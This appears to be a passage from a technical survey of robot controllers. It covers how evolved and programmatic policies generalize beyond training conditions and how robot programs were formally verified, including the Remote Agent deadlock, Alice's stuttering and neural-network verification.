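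Two other papers from 2026 come closer to measuring readability. Berenz and colleagues counted the logic in Pepper's script, which shows how much a person can find by reading the script, but not whether they would understand it. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* measures understanding more directly, with a prediction test.

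## Whether the programs worked in situations they were not built for

Tracing a program by hand checks only the situations the reader thinks of, and testing it checks only the situations in the test, so a robot that passes both checks may still fail in an unfamiliar corridor. In the early 1990s, Craig Reynolds used genetic programming to evolve steering programs for simulated vehicles and found that his choice of test strongly affected how well the programs handled new situations.

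At first, every program was tested under the same repeatable conditions, and the programs that evolved were brittle. If the vehicle always starts in the same place and its sensors always return the same readings, a program can score well with a series of turns that happens to suit that one run. A slight disturbance then sends it into a wall. In 1994 Reynolds evolved corridor-following programs with random noise in the range sensors and the steering. Each program's score was its worst result in four trials. The programs that evolved followed the corridor despite the noise.

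Scoring a program by its worst result makes it much harder to do well by luck. Suppose one program gets through the corridor in 70% of noisy trials and another in 95%. The weaker program gets through four trials in a row only 24% of the time, compared with 81% for the better one, so selection favors the better program much more reliably than it would after a single trial. As Ebner and Zell point out, though, Reynolds worked only in simulation, so his results don't show that a program that tolerates simulated noise will also cope with a physical corridor.

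### The number of starting positions

Lee (1997), in the University of Edinburgh doctoral thesis *Evolving Robots*, evolved programs to keep a simulated robot away from obstacles. The programs combined comparisons, such as "sensor 4 reads at least 0.43", with AND, OR and NOT. Lee defined 25 starting positions and varied how many of them each program faced during evolution, to measure how much this affected reliability. The final program of each run then went through 1,000 much longer tests with new starting positions, random noise and altered surroundings. Lee called a program reliable if it avoided every collision in at least 990 of these tests.

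| Starting positions per program | Reliable programs from ten runs | Collision-free tests, weakest program |
|---|---|---|
| 1, redrawn each generation | 3 | 0% |
| 5, redrawn each generation | 6 | 45.5% |
| 10, redrawn each generation | 7 | 61.6% |
| 15, redrawn each generation | 9 | 82.4% |
| All 25 | 10 | 99.2% |

All 50 programs came from the same language, simulated robot and search method, yet some almost never collided and one collided in every test. The form of the controller can't explain this difference. Ebner and Zell found a similar pattern in simulation, where 2 of 20 runs succeeded when they scored each program from one starting position, 6 of 20 with two, and 8 of 20 with three.

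More starting positions also take more computing time, so Lee calculated the expected time needed to repeat a run until it succeeds. If one run with all 25 positions takes time $C$, the expected total is about $1.09C$ with 25 positions and $0.72C$ with 15. The same formula gives only about $0.12C$ for a single position, because each run is so short. But most single-position runs produce unreliable programs, so this saving is safe only if someone tests the results thoroughly enough to reject the unreliable ones.

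### The reality gap

A program that works from every starting position in a simulator may still fail on a physical robot, a loss of performance that researchers call the *reality gap*. Brooks warned in 1992 that programs developed on simulated robots would probably fail on real ones, because it is very hard to simulate how physical sensors and motors behave. Koza's simulated wall follower, for instance, had perfect sonars.

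In 1995, Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey of the University of Sussex evolved neural networks, rather than programs, to control a simulated Khepera, the miniature robot that Nordin and Banzhaf had used. They varied the amount of noise in the simulation and then ran the networks on the physical robot. The robot's behaviour matched the simulation best when the simulated noise was realistic. A controller evolved with too little noise can come to depend on exact readings that no physical sensor provides, and one evolved with too much might rely on the noise itself, for instance on random jolts that free it from corners. This reasoning applies equally to programs.

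Evolving controllers directly on the robot avoids the gap between simulation and reality but takes a long time. One of Lee's obstacle-avoidance runs tested 4,000 programs for three minutes each, which would have taken more than eight days of continuous driving on a physical robot. Lee estimated that simulation was 100 to 1,000 times faster for such a task.

Lee also argued that a simulator doesn't have to be exact. The evolved programs still worked when the simulated surroundings changed, so Lee could treat the physical world as one more changed environment, provided it was similar enough to the simulation. To make the simulation similar enough, Lee built it from the robot's own measurements. The Khepera faced an object at various distances and turned through a full circle in steps of 2°, while a program recorded its sensor readings ten times at each step and stored the averages. A second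 table stored how far the robot moved and turned in response to each motor command. These measurements captured differences between individual sensors of the same type, which a single equation for all of them would leave out.

### Evolved programs on a Khepera

Lee evolved programs for three tasks, with ten simulated runs for each. Eight runs succeeded for avoiding obstacles, nine for pushing a box and ten for circling around a box. Lee then transferred one successful program for each task to the physical Khepera and tested it ten times from different positions. All three programs passed every test. A fourth program, for exploring an enclosure, also behaved much as it had in simulation, but Lee doesn't say how many times it was tested.

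This is better evidence of transfer than Koza and Rice's box-pushing results, which came entirely from simulation. But ten tests are too few to show that a program meets anything like the 99% standard Lee used in the simulator, because a program that fails one time in five has an 11% chance of passing ten independent tests in a row.

In a later experiment, Lee needed a robot that would circle a box while repeatedly turning to face it, so that it could look for a light beyond the box. All ten simulated runs produced programs with perfect scores, but the programs circled in two different ways. Lee transferred both kinds to the Khepera, and only one worked. The other switched its motors rapidly between forward and reverse. Lee had measured each motor command by running it for 100 steps and averaging the movement, so the simulated robot, unlike the physical one, responded to every reversal as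 if its motors had been running steadily.

Random noise might not have exposed this fault, because the simulator's error was systematic. Any controller that reversed the motors so often would have had the same problem. This problem would also void a T-R program's guarantee of reaching its goal.

In a larger controller, which switched between circling the box and pushing it towards a light, Lee used the kind of circling program that did transfer. Nine of ten simulated runs produced a successful switching program. Lee ran one on the Khepera and reported that it behaved similarly, but couldn't record its exact path because the cables for the light, the robot and the box became tangled.

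### Evolution on a full-sized robot

In one experiment, Ebner and Zell evolved wall-avoiding programs directly on a full-sized service robot instead of in simulation. The robot drove in a blocked-off section of corridor, about 1.6 by 6.3 metres. Unlike a Khepera, it could do serious damage in a collision, so a test ended as soon as a sonar detected anything within 40 cm or its casing touched something. The run took 197 hours of testing over two months, with pauses to change the batteries.

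The programs lasted an average of 12.9 seconds in the first generation and 196.7 seconds, out of a possible 300, by generation 40. The best program, which had 457 nodes, survived eight of ten further tests. The reality gap can't have caused the two failures, because the program had evolved on the same robot in the same corridor. Each program had been scored from only two starting positions, which may not have been enough. Ebner and Zell were able to run the experiment only once, so they couldn't measure how often such a run would succeed.

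The experiment, described as a real-world replication of Koza's wall follower, shows that the same kind of search can work on a physical robot with suitable primitives. It doesn't show that a program can move from simulation to reality, because a new program was evolved on the robot.

Simulated tests show that hand-designed controllers can be brittle too, not just evolved ones. One program followed the wall on its right in a large environment but hit a door in a smaller one. A longer program, which searched for a wall before following it, worked in both. A third program combined an evolved rule for staying in the middle of a corridor with a handwritten rule for turning when the way ahead was blocked. It had trouble with thin obstacles that it approached end-on.

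### Moving the furniture

Controllers that use cameras face a further difficulty, because a new room can differ in appearance as well as shape. In *Generalization Performance of Vision Based Controllers for Mobile Robots*, Barate and Manzanera evolved programs for a simulated robot that had to reach a target in a room with three bookshelves. They evolved the programs first to imitate a person's driving and then to drive the robot on their own. They scored each program by how close the robot came to the target and how long it spent near obstacles, averaged over four journeys.

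Barate and Manzanera compared two kinds of program. In the first, evolution could combine image processing, the target's direction and the motor commands in any way. The second had a fixed structure in which the robot drove towards the target unless an obstacle was near, in which case a separate program took over to avoid it. Evolution filled in the parts for detecting and avoiding obstacles. The two kinds scored similarly in the original room.

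Barate and Manzanera then moved the bookshelves, starting points and targets. The best program with the fixed outline reached three of four targets and touched obstacles only slightly more often than before. The best free-form program ignored the target's direction and reached one target by chance. It had scored fairly well in the original room by moving fast and avoiding obstacles. The fixed outline helped because it made pursuing the target part of every program, so evolution couldn't remove it.

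The figure of three out of four is probably optimistic. Barate and Manzanera picked these two examples because they performed best in the rearranged room, so that room was no longer an independent test of them. They also found that the best programs in the original room were generally not the best in the new one, so a designer who kept the top scorer from training would probably have chosen a program that did worse in the new room.

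Barate and Manzanera also tested a physical robot. In *Learning Vision Algorithms for Real Mobile Robots with Genetic Programming*, they recorded a camera's images and a person's steering commands on 20 short drives along a corridor, then evolved programs to reproduce the commands from the images. One program used a chain of 29 image filters, most of which widened the edge between the dark floor and the pale wall enough for a later step to measure it.

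In about ten tests in the same corridor, with the robot starting at an angle of roughly 30°, this program failed once, when it turned into an opening in the wall. In a second corridor that looked very different, the robot reached the end in one direction but failed at two obstacles on the way back. The program could handle situations outside the recorded drives, but like Martin's evolved vision programs, it still depended on how its surroundings looked.

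### Racing on unseen tracks

Machine-learning researchers call a test *out-of-distribution* if its situations differ in kind from those used for training. Papers on programmatic policies often claim that programs do better than neural networks on such tests. A prominent example is Verma and colleagues' 2018 racing experiment, in which they trained programs and networks on one track and tested them on others. Their method searched for a program that chose actions similar to those of a trained neural network, then adjusted the program to drive better.

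The networks were faster on the training tracks, but all of them crashed on the unseen ones, while the programs finished every track. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly. An example program in the racing language supports this idea. It adjusts the accelerator to keep the engine near a set speed, which is slightly higher when the car is in the middle of the track, rather than driving as fast as possible.

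To test their explanation, Rajabpour and colleagues trained new networks with a more cautious reward. At each moment, the car earned

$$\beta V\cos\theta - V|\sin\theta| - V|d|,$$

where $V$ is its speed, $\theta$ is its angle to the track and $d$ is its distance from the centre line. The original experiment used $\beta = 1$, and the new one used $\beta = 0.5$. Suppose the car is at an angle of 20° and $d$ is 0.2. With the original reward it earns about $0.40V$, so driving faster pays. With the cautious reward it earns about $-0.07V$, so it does better to slow down until it has straightened out.

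| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17; 13 of 30 networks learned it |
| G-Track-2 (unseen) | 1:40 | Crashed after 1,608 m | 1:48; 76% of the 13 finished |
| E-Road (unseen) | 1:51 | Crashed after 1,902 m | 1:54; 69% of the 13 finished |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24; 4 of 15 networks learned it |
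| Alpine-2 (unseen) | 3:16 | Crashed after 1,688 m | 3:13; all 4 finished |
| Ruudskogen (unseen) | 3:19 | Crashed after 3,232 m | 2:46; all 4 finished |

*Lap times are in minutes and seconds. The first two columns of results are Verma and colleagues' figures for three models each, and the crash distances are averages.*

The same kind of controller crashed on every unseen track when trained with one reward and usually finished when trained with the other, so using a network did not make the original crashes inevitable. But the percentages exclude networks that never learned their training track. Of the 30 networks trained on G-Track-1, only ten both learned it and finished G-Track-2.

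Speed alone doesn't explain all the results either. On G-Track-1, the programs were faster than the cautious networks and still finished both unseen tracks every time. On Aalborg, the networks were faster than the programs, and the networks that learned the track finished both unseen tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues also conjectured that the programs would stop generalizing if a better search made them faster on the training tracks, but they didn't test this.

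Speed also complicates the comparison between Flakey and CARMEL in the 1992 robot competition. Flakey touched nothing, but it drove more slowly than CARMEL and so had more time to react.

### What the controller can observe

Rajabpour and colleagues also re-examined experiments in Karel, a simulated grid world in which an agent moves between cells and handles markers. The agents trained on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 cells and were then tested on the same tasks on a grid of 100 by 100. In earlier work, programs had performed much better on the larger grid than networks had. But the programs could test only the agent's immediate surroundings, while one of the networks received the entire grid.

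Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small, simple network the same local information as the programs, plus the agent's last action. The last action matters because a cell on a staircase can look the same whether the agent is going up or down. The table gives average scores on the small grids and then on the large one, with 1 as the best possible score.

| Task | Program | Network with the whole grid | Memory network with a local view | Simple network with a local view and last action |
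|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The simple network matched or beat the programs on all five tasks, although neither did well on Harvester in the large grid. A local view makes it easier to learn a rule such as "follow the wall on the right", which works in a maze of any size. A network that receives the whole grid can learn accidental connections between distant cells and the right action. But a local view wasn't enough by itself, since the memory network also had one and still failed on most of the large grids. Rajabpour and colleagues attributed this to the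 memory network being harder to train.

The early experiments show the effect of such choices even more directly, because they varied the choices while keeping the same type of controller. Ebner and Zell's search found nothing until they merged the sonars and made other changes to the primitives, and Lee's success rate rose from three runs in ten to all ten with more starting positions. When a program outperforms a network, the program's form is a convincing explanation only if both had similar inputs and training situations, and if training encouraged careful driving to a similar degree in both.

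### Tasks that need a growing memory

On another task, getting a car out of a parking space, both networks and programs usually failed when the gap was tighter than in training. The gap between the neighbouring cars was 12.0 to 13.5 units in training and 11.0 to 12.0 in the test. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 programs and 15 networks and tried each from 100 starting positions. On average, the networks succeeded in 86% of training cases and 18% of test cases, while the programs succeeded in 26% and 16%.

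The programs' average score therefore fell less, but the networks' average on the test was still slightly higher. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did. That difference is weak evidence, because if the networks had the same success rate as the programs, there would still be about a 36% chance that none of the 15 solved every case.

Rajabpour and colleagues think the case for programs is stronger on tasks that need data structures such as stacks and queues, which are hard for networks to learn. They designed a maze with wide corridors and few walls, where following one wall may not lead to the goal. An agent can find the shortest route with *breadth-first search*, which uses a queue, a list that releases items in the order they arrived. The program puts the starting cell in the queue, then repeatedly takes out the first cell and adds its unvisited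 neighbours to the end. Cells one step away come out before cells two steps away, so the first route to reach the goal is also the shortest. A 100-by-100 maze can have 25 times as many cells as a 20-by-20 one, but the same program works for both because the queue can grow.

Thirty networks with a built-in memory averaged 0.09 out of 1 on the 20-by-20 mazes used for training and 0.11 on the larger ones. Rajabpour and colleagues generated programs by running FunSearch once, with an open language model writing the code. After 21 rounds, it produced a breadth-first search that scored 1.00 on both sizes.

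The experiment shows that a program can generalize perfectly on this kind of problem, but it isn't a fair comparison with networks. The prompt told the language model how to obtain the complete map of the walls and the position of the goal, and the winning program uses both, whereas the task description implies that the networks had only a local view. Breadth-first search is also a textbook method, so the language model had very likely encountered it in training. The experiment didn't test whether FunSearch could write a program restricted to the local view, which would have to explore and map the maze before searching for the shortest route.

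## What proofs and tests established about reliability

A short proof shows that breadth-first search finds a shortest route in every maze, so nobody has to test it on each one. Proofs about robot programs are harder because they have to describe the robot's surroundings as well as the program. In 1994, Nilsson left proofs that T-R programs work to future research. He expected them to need assumptions about the environment, since some environments might prevent a robot from ever reaching its goal. But he thought a checker with a model of what each action does could at least test the regression property and report any violations.

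Such a checker could also search for situations that no condition covers, which would have exposed the fault in Morales Illán's drone program. It would have caught the version of *goto* whose moving rule switches off one unit short of the goal. But it would miss a 20° compass error if its model had an accurate compass.

### Proving that a robot delivers a can

Dongol, Hayes and Robinson (2014), in *Reasoning about goal-directed real-time teleo-reactive programs*, went further and proved that a program reaches its goal by a deadline. Their example is an imaginary robot that has to take a can from a table to a depot. With the wording simplified and one subprogram merged into another, the program is:

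```
robot
  can in depot, and gripper open or robot elsewhere  → nil
  can in depot                                       → open-gripper
  holding a can                                      → go-depot
  T                                                  → collect

go-depot
  facing depot                                       → move
  T                                                  → rotate

collect
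  facing and touching a can                          → close-gripper
  facing a can with gripper open                     → move
  facing a can                                       → open-gripper
  T                                                  → rotate
```

A durative action such as "move" achieves nothing in a single instant, so Dongol and colleagues reasoned about intervals of time. They wrote each claim in the form

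$$\{r\}\; P\; \{q\},$$

which means that over any interval in which the *rely condition* $r$ holds and program $P$ is running, the *guarantee* $q$ also holds. The rely condition describes the environment, and it may not mention anything that the program itself controls. For the can robot, the guarantee is that if there is a can on the table at the start of a long enough interval, the robot will have delivered one by the end.

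To prove this, Dongol and colleagues broke the claim down into smaller claims about single actions, generated these with a short Prolog program, and proved them by hand. Seven of the claims are that an action brings about a higher condition within a certain time, which is Nilsson's regression property with a deadline. The other six are that an action doesn't spoil the condition that sustains it before then.

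The deadline for the whole task is the sum of the deadlines for the seven steps. Suppose the robot turns through a full circle in 6 seconds, crosses the longest distance on the table in 10 and opens or closes its gripper in 2. It may have to turn to find a can, open the gripper, drive to the can, close the gripper, turn to find the depot, drive there and open the gripper again. The total is

$$6 + 2 + 10 + 2 + 6 + 10 + 2 = 38 \text{ seconds}.$$

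The rely condition emerged from the proof. Whenever one of the 13 claims could fail because of something in the environment, Dongol and colleagues added an assumption to exclude it, and then weakened the assumption as far as they could. They ended up with five:

- The sensors are accurate and respond without delay.
- If there is a can on the table but the robot can't see one, at least one can stays where it is.
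- A can that the robot sees but isn't holding stays where it is.
- The depot doesn't move.
- Nobody takes a can out of the robot's grip, or out of the depot while the robot is letting go of it.

The third assumption rules out the person in Clark and Robinson's example who moves a bottle whenever the robot gets close, so the proof doesn't show that the robot can cope with such a person. It does identify exactly which kinds of interference could stop the robot. It also covers recovery once interference has ended. The can program's actions depend only on the current situation, so the proof applies equally to an interval that begins just after somebody has knocked a can out of the gripper. If a can is still on the table and nobody interferes for the next 38 seconds, the robot will deliver one.

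The example also assumes that the robot can reach full speed or stop instantly, and that it drives in a perfectly straight line. Dongol and colleagues intended it to demonstrate their logic and did not run the program on a physical robot. Clark and colleagues later used a different logic to prove key properties of an example program in TeleoR, the extension of Nilsson's language.

### Sensors that take samples

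No computer satisfies the first assumption in the list, because a computer reads its sensors at intervals. Dongol and Hayes (2011), in *Approximating Idealised Real-Time Specifications Using Time Bands*, worked out what this costs for a two-rule T-R program that controls a pump in a mine:

```
methane ≥ C  → sound-alarm and stop-pump
T            → pump-water
```

The pump removes water, but it could cause an explosion if it runs while the methane level is at or above a critical value $C$. If sensing is continuous and the pump stops instantly, the proof that it never runs at those levels takes only a few lines. When the level is at least $C$, the first rule applies and the pump is off. When the level is below $C$, the safety requirement doesn't restrict the pump.

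With sampling, the methane can pass $C$ just after a reading, and the pump will keep running until the next one. The program therefore has to stop the pump at a lower level. Dongol and Hayes assumed a limit on how much the methane level can change in a given time. If $\Delta(t)$ is the largest possible change in time $t$, and the program takes a sample within every period of length $t_M$, the new threshold $D$ has to satisfy

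$$D \le C - \Delta(t_M).$$

A physical pump also needs time to stop. If this takes up to $t_P$, the threshold has to be lower still:

$$E < C - \Delta(t_M + t_P).$$

Suppose the critical methane level is 1% and methane can rise by at most 0.01 percentage points per second. If the program samples every 5 seconds, it has to stop an ideal pump, which stops instantly, at 0.95%. If the pump takes another 10 seconds to stop, the threshold has to be below 0.85%. A program proved correct for the ideal pump would therefore make the mine unsafe if it controlled the slower one, even though the proof was valid.

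The revised proof still depends on the assumed limit. If miners broke into a pocket of gas and the level jumped by half a percentage point, the pump could be running in dangerous air. Stanley's engineers had to make a similar allowance for late data in a far larger program, but discovered during the race that some sensor data arrived later than they had planned for.

A program that tests several sensors can also go wrong because it reads them at slightly different moments. In Nilsson's bar program, the robot may grab the bar when it is at the bar's centre and facing it. The robot could be at the centre but facing the wrong way when the program checks its position. If somebody then pushes it to one side and turns it towards the bar before the program checks its heading, both tests come out true, although the two conditions were never true together. Dongol and Hayes defined such anomalies precisely,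 but their mine example avoids them because its safety rule depends on the methane sensor alone.

Dongol and colleagues' proof also covers only safety, meaning that something bad never happens, while the can robot's proof concerns progress, meaning that something good eventually happens. They reported that early attempts to prove progress with sampled sensors were difficult because the program's observations can differ from the actual state of the world, and they left the problem for later work.

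### Four serious errors in the Remote Agent

People wrote short programs for the can robot and the mine pump to suit a method of proof, whereas engineers wrote NASA's Remote Agent, a large program, to control a spacecraft. In May 1999 it took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe for testing new technology. One part drew up plans, another diagnosed faults, and an executive carried out the plans by running many tasks at once. The executive's lowest layer was ESL, which *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund, Lowry and Penix, 2001) describes as a domain-specific language. Gat, who had earlier written ALFA for layered robots, developed ESL.

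Parallel tasks are hard to test because the result can depend on the order in which the computer runs their steps. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a test run tries only one. A *model checker*, such as the widely used SPIN, is a program that examines every possible order in a simplified model with a finite number of states. If the model can violate a stated property, the checker prints the steps that lead to the violation.

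In April and May 1997, while the Remote Agent was still in development, a team at NASA's Ames Research Center used SPIN to check part of the executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes this work, which focused on how tasks reserve the conditions they depend on. A task that needs the camera on, for example, locks "camera on" in a table so that no other task can turn the camera off. A background program, the *daemon*, compares this table with a database of the spacecraft's actual state. If the camera fails, the daemon interrupts the tasks that depend on it.

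The team checked two properties. Every task should release its locks before it ends, and whenever a locked condition breaks, all the tasks that rely on it should eventually stop. They found five errors. One violated the first property, three violated the second, and the fifth only made some code run twice. The developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found the errors.

One of the errors concerned how the daemon went to sleep. It was supposed to sleep only when nothing had changed since its last check, so it kept count of events. SPIN produced this sequence:

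1. The daemon checks the table and finds no problem.
2. It compares the event counts, finds nothing new and decides to sleep.
3. Before it does so, a condition breaks and the event count goes up.
4. The daemon goes to sleep without responding to the event.

The team proposed putting both the comparison and the wait in a *critical section*, code that the scheduler may not interrupt. An event could then arrive only before the comparison, which would detect it, or after the daemon was asleep and ready to be woken.

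To make the check possible, the team spent about 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of LISP to a 500-line model with only a few tasks and conditions. SPIN then explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states for each version of the model, in at most 20 seconds. The check was an excellent way to find faults, because every error in the model was also an error in the LISP program. But the team had simplified the program informally, so the check couldn't rule out other errors in the parts of the executive they had left out.

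### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on the morning of 17 May 1999. It had achieved 70% of the experiment's objectives by early the next morning, when the executive stopped responding. Two of its tasks were in a *deadlock*, each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. The event one task needed had arrived after the task compared its event counts but before it began to wait. SPIN had exposed the same error two years earlier in a different part of the program.

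The Ames team had not checked that part because it didn't exist in 1997. Their purpose was also to try out the method, and they had neither the assignment nor the resources to check the whole executive. The developers knew about the error in the daemon, but similar code written later contained the same error.

Ground tests had also missed the deadlock. The Remote Agent's developers had found and fixed between 100 and 200 bugs in 18 months of testing, but this one had not appeared in more than 300 hours of tests of the complete system. In space, it appeared within a day. A random fault can follow this pattern. If it occurs once in 100 hours on average, it has a 5% chance of staying hidden for 300 hours and a 21% chance of appearing on any given day. The real odds for this deadlock are unknown because the timing of tasks, as Havelund and colleagues point out, is very sensitive to the computer's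 surroundings, which were different in flight.

The project's engineers used data from the spacecraft to find the cause by late that afternoon. On the Friday they ran a new six-hour scenario, which achieved the remaining objectives. They also wrote a correction but didn't send it to the spacecraft, because they had not tested it enough and considered a second deadlock very unlikely.

The Ames team gave themselves a weekend to find the error without help from the people who had already found it. One group read the source code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group, who didn't know which lines the first suspected, wrote a small model in Java. The team's translator, Java PathFinder, converted it for the model checker SPIN, which found the deadlock. Some members had recognized the pattern from 1997, and the checker confirmed their suspicion. Because people had narrowed the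 search first, the experiment doesn't show that a model checker can find such an error unaided in a large program.

The weekend model also simplified the event counter in a way that could go wrong. The actual counter could grow without limit, which would have given the model infinitely many states, so the team made it count 0, 1, 2 and then start again at 0. Three events in a row return this counter to its earlier value, so a task that checks it detects no change. The team hadn't proved that every error in the program would still appear in the simplified model. They later built a tool that replaced the counter with true-or-false facts, such as "the two counts are equal", and used an automated prover to ensure that the simplified program still covered everything the original could do.

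### Why Alice stuttered

Alice, the California Institute of Technology's entry in the 2007 Urban Challenge, completed two of its three tasks at the qualifying event. In the third, it had to turn left across traffic. Alice got stuck at a sharp corner and kept starting and stopping in the middle of the intersection, where it nearly caused a collision. It didn't qualify for the final.

The team traced the behaviour to three modules. The planner had produced a path with a sharp left turn. To protect the steering mechanism, the controller limited how quickly the wheels could steer at low speed, so Alice couldn't follow the path and drifted off it. An obstacle-avoidance module then braked because the car had strayed too far from its path. The steering limit still applied at the lower speed, so the cycle repeated. Each module worked as its designers intended, as in the later collision between Talos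 and Skynet, but here all the modules were in one car.

Suppose a car can steer its wheels by at most 10° per second and a corner requires 30°. The car needs three seconds to turn them that far, and at two metres per second it covers six metres in that time. If the path reaches its sharpest point after three metres, the car will miss it however good the steering rule is, so the planner has to take the controller's limits into account.

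Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues modelled the planner, the controller and the car together in *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems* to find out what a safe path would look like. A *hybrid* model combines smooth changes, such as those in the car's position and heading, with sudden changes made by software. In their model, the controller issues commands at roughly regular intervals, while new paths and other information can arrive at any time in between.

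The aim was to show that a safe set of states is *invariant*, meaning that a car that starts inside the set never leaves it. The method combines a condition at the edge of the set, where the motion must not point outwards, with the time between commands, during which the car follows an old one. Suppose the car may stray up to 1 metre from its path, drifts sideways at no more than half a metre per second, and gets a new command every tenth of a second. It can then drift up to 5 cm between commands. If it is less than 95 cm from the path when a command arrives, it can't reach the limit before the next one. If it is further out, the command has to steer it back. Checking these two cases is much easier than checking every possible journey.

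With this method they proved that the car stays within a bounded distance of its path and makes progress along it, provided that the path meets geometric conditions. These limit how sharply the path can turn, so that the controller has room to carry out each turn. *Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems* (2008), an early version of the work, already derived such conditions. The planner used at the qualifying event did not restrict its paths in this way, so the proof also identified a requirement that the planner would have to meet.

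Wongpiromsarn and colleagues proved the properties of Alice's system by hand, though software can check the same conditions automatically for some simpler systems. The proofs depend on the model of the car and do not cover faulty perception. If a sensor misplaces the road's edge, Alice may follow a path that suits the road as sensed but leads into a ditch. Testing was also incomplete, because engineers can reproduce a dangerous interaction only after they have thought of it or encountered it on the road.

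### Decision trees extracted from networks

In these early cases, people wrote the control program first and then looked for a proof. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presented VIPER, a method that extracts a decision tree from a trained neural network in order to verify the tree. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the ball is left of the paddle, and each final branch, or *leaf*, gives an action.

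VIPER trains the tree to imitate the network. It lets the tree control the simulated robot or game, records the network's choice in each situation the tree gets into, and trains a new tree on the enlarged collection. A small tree can't copy every choice, so VIPER gives more weight to situations $s$ where a mistake is costly:

$$\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the network's estimate of the long-term reward for action $a$, as in OBELIX's Q-learning, and $V(s)$ is the estimate for the best action. If the best and worst actions are worth 10 and 9, the situation has a weight of 1. If they are worth 10 and −5, it has a weight of 15, and the tree is much more likely to learn the right choice.

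The tree is easier to verify than the network because a few inequalities describe the region where each leaf applies. In a simple game with known rules, a solver can combine these inequalities with equations for the ball's motion and search for a way to lose. Bastani and colleagues proved that one tree never loses a toy version of the video game Pong and that another keeps a pole on a cart stable. For a version closer to the original Pong, they proved a more modest property, robustness, which means small changes in the input don't change the tree's action.

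These proofs cover games and simulations whose equations the researchers knew. They resemble the proof for the can robot more than the check of the Remote Agent, because the controller and its surroundings were both small enough to describe completely. VIPER's contribution was to derive the small controller from a learned one, so nobody had to write it.

Siboni and colleagues (2026) have since applied verification to an industrial task, auditing 174 steel-rolling programs. The audit established safety but not progress, so the best-scoring program could pass and still stall. Proving progress would also have required a rely condition describing the operating conditions, which might not have covered the unfamiliar conditions in which the program stalled.

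### Verifying neural controllers

Researchers can now verify some neural controllers without first turning them into programs. An early success was *Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, including Kochenderfer, who had evolved T-R programs. They checked 45 networks from a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise.

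Each unit can therefore be in one of two modes, which gives $2^{300}$ combinations. Most are impossible or irrelevant to the property being proved, and the solver chose a unit's mode only when it had to. For most of the networks, Katz and colleagues proved that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed, the network never advises that the way is clear. This proof covers only a single piece of advice. Proving that two aircraft never collide would also require a model of how both move after each piece of advice, just as the VIPER proof required a model of the ball.

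A controller written as a program is often easier to verify than a network, because a small tree or rule list divides the possible situations into far fewer cases. But a large program with parallel tasks can be harder to verify than a small network. The Remote Agent's executive was written in readable LISP, but the Ames team still had to discard most of it before SPIN could check the rest.
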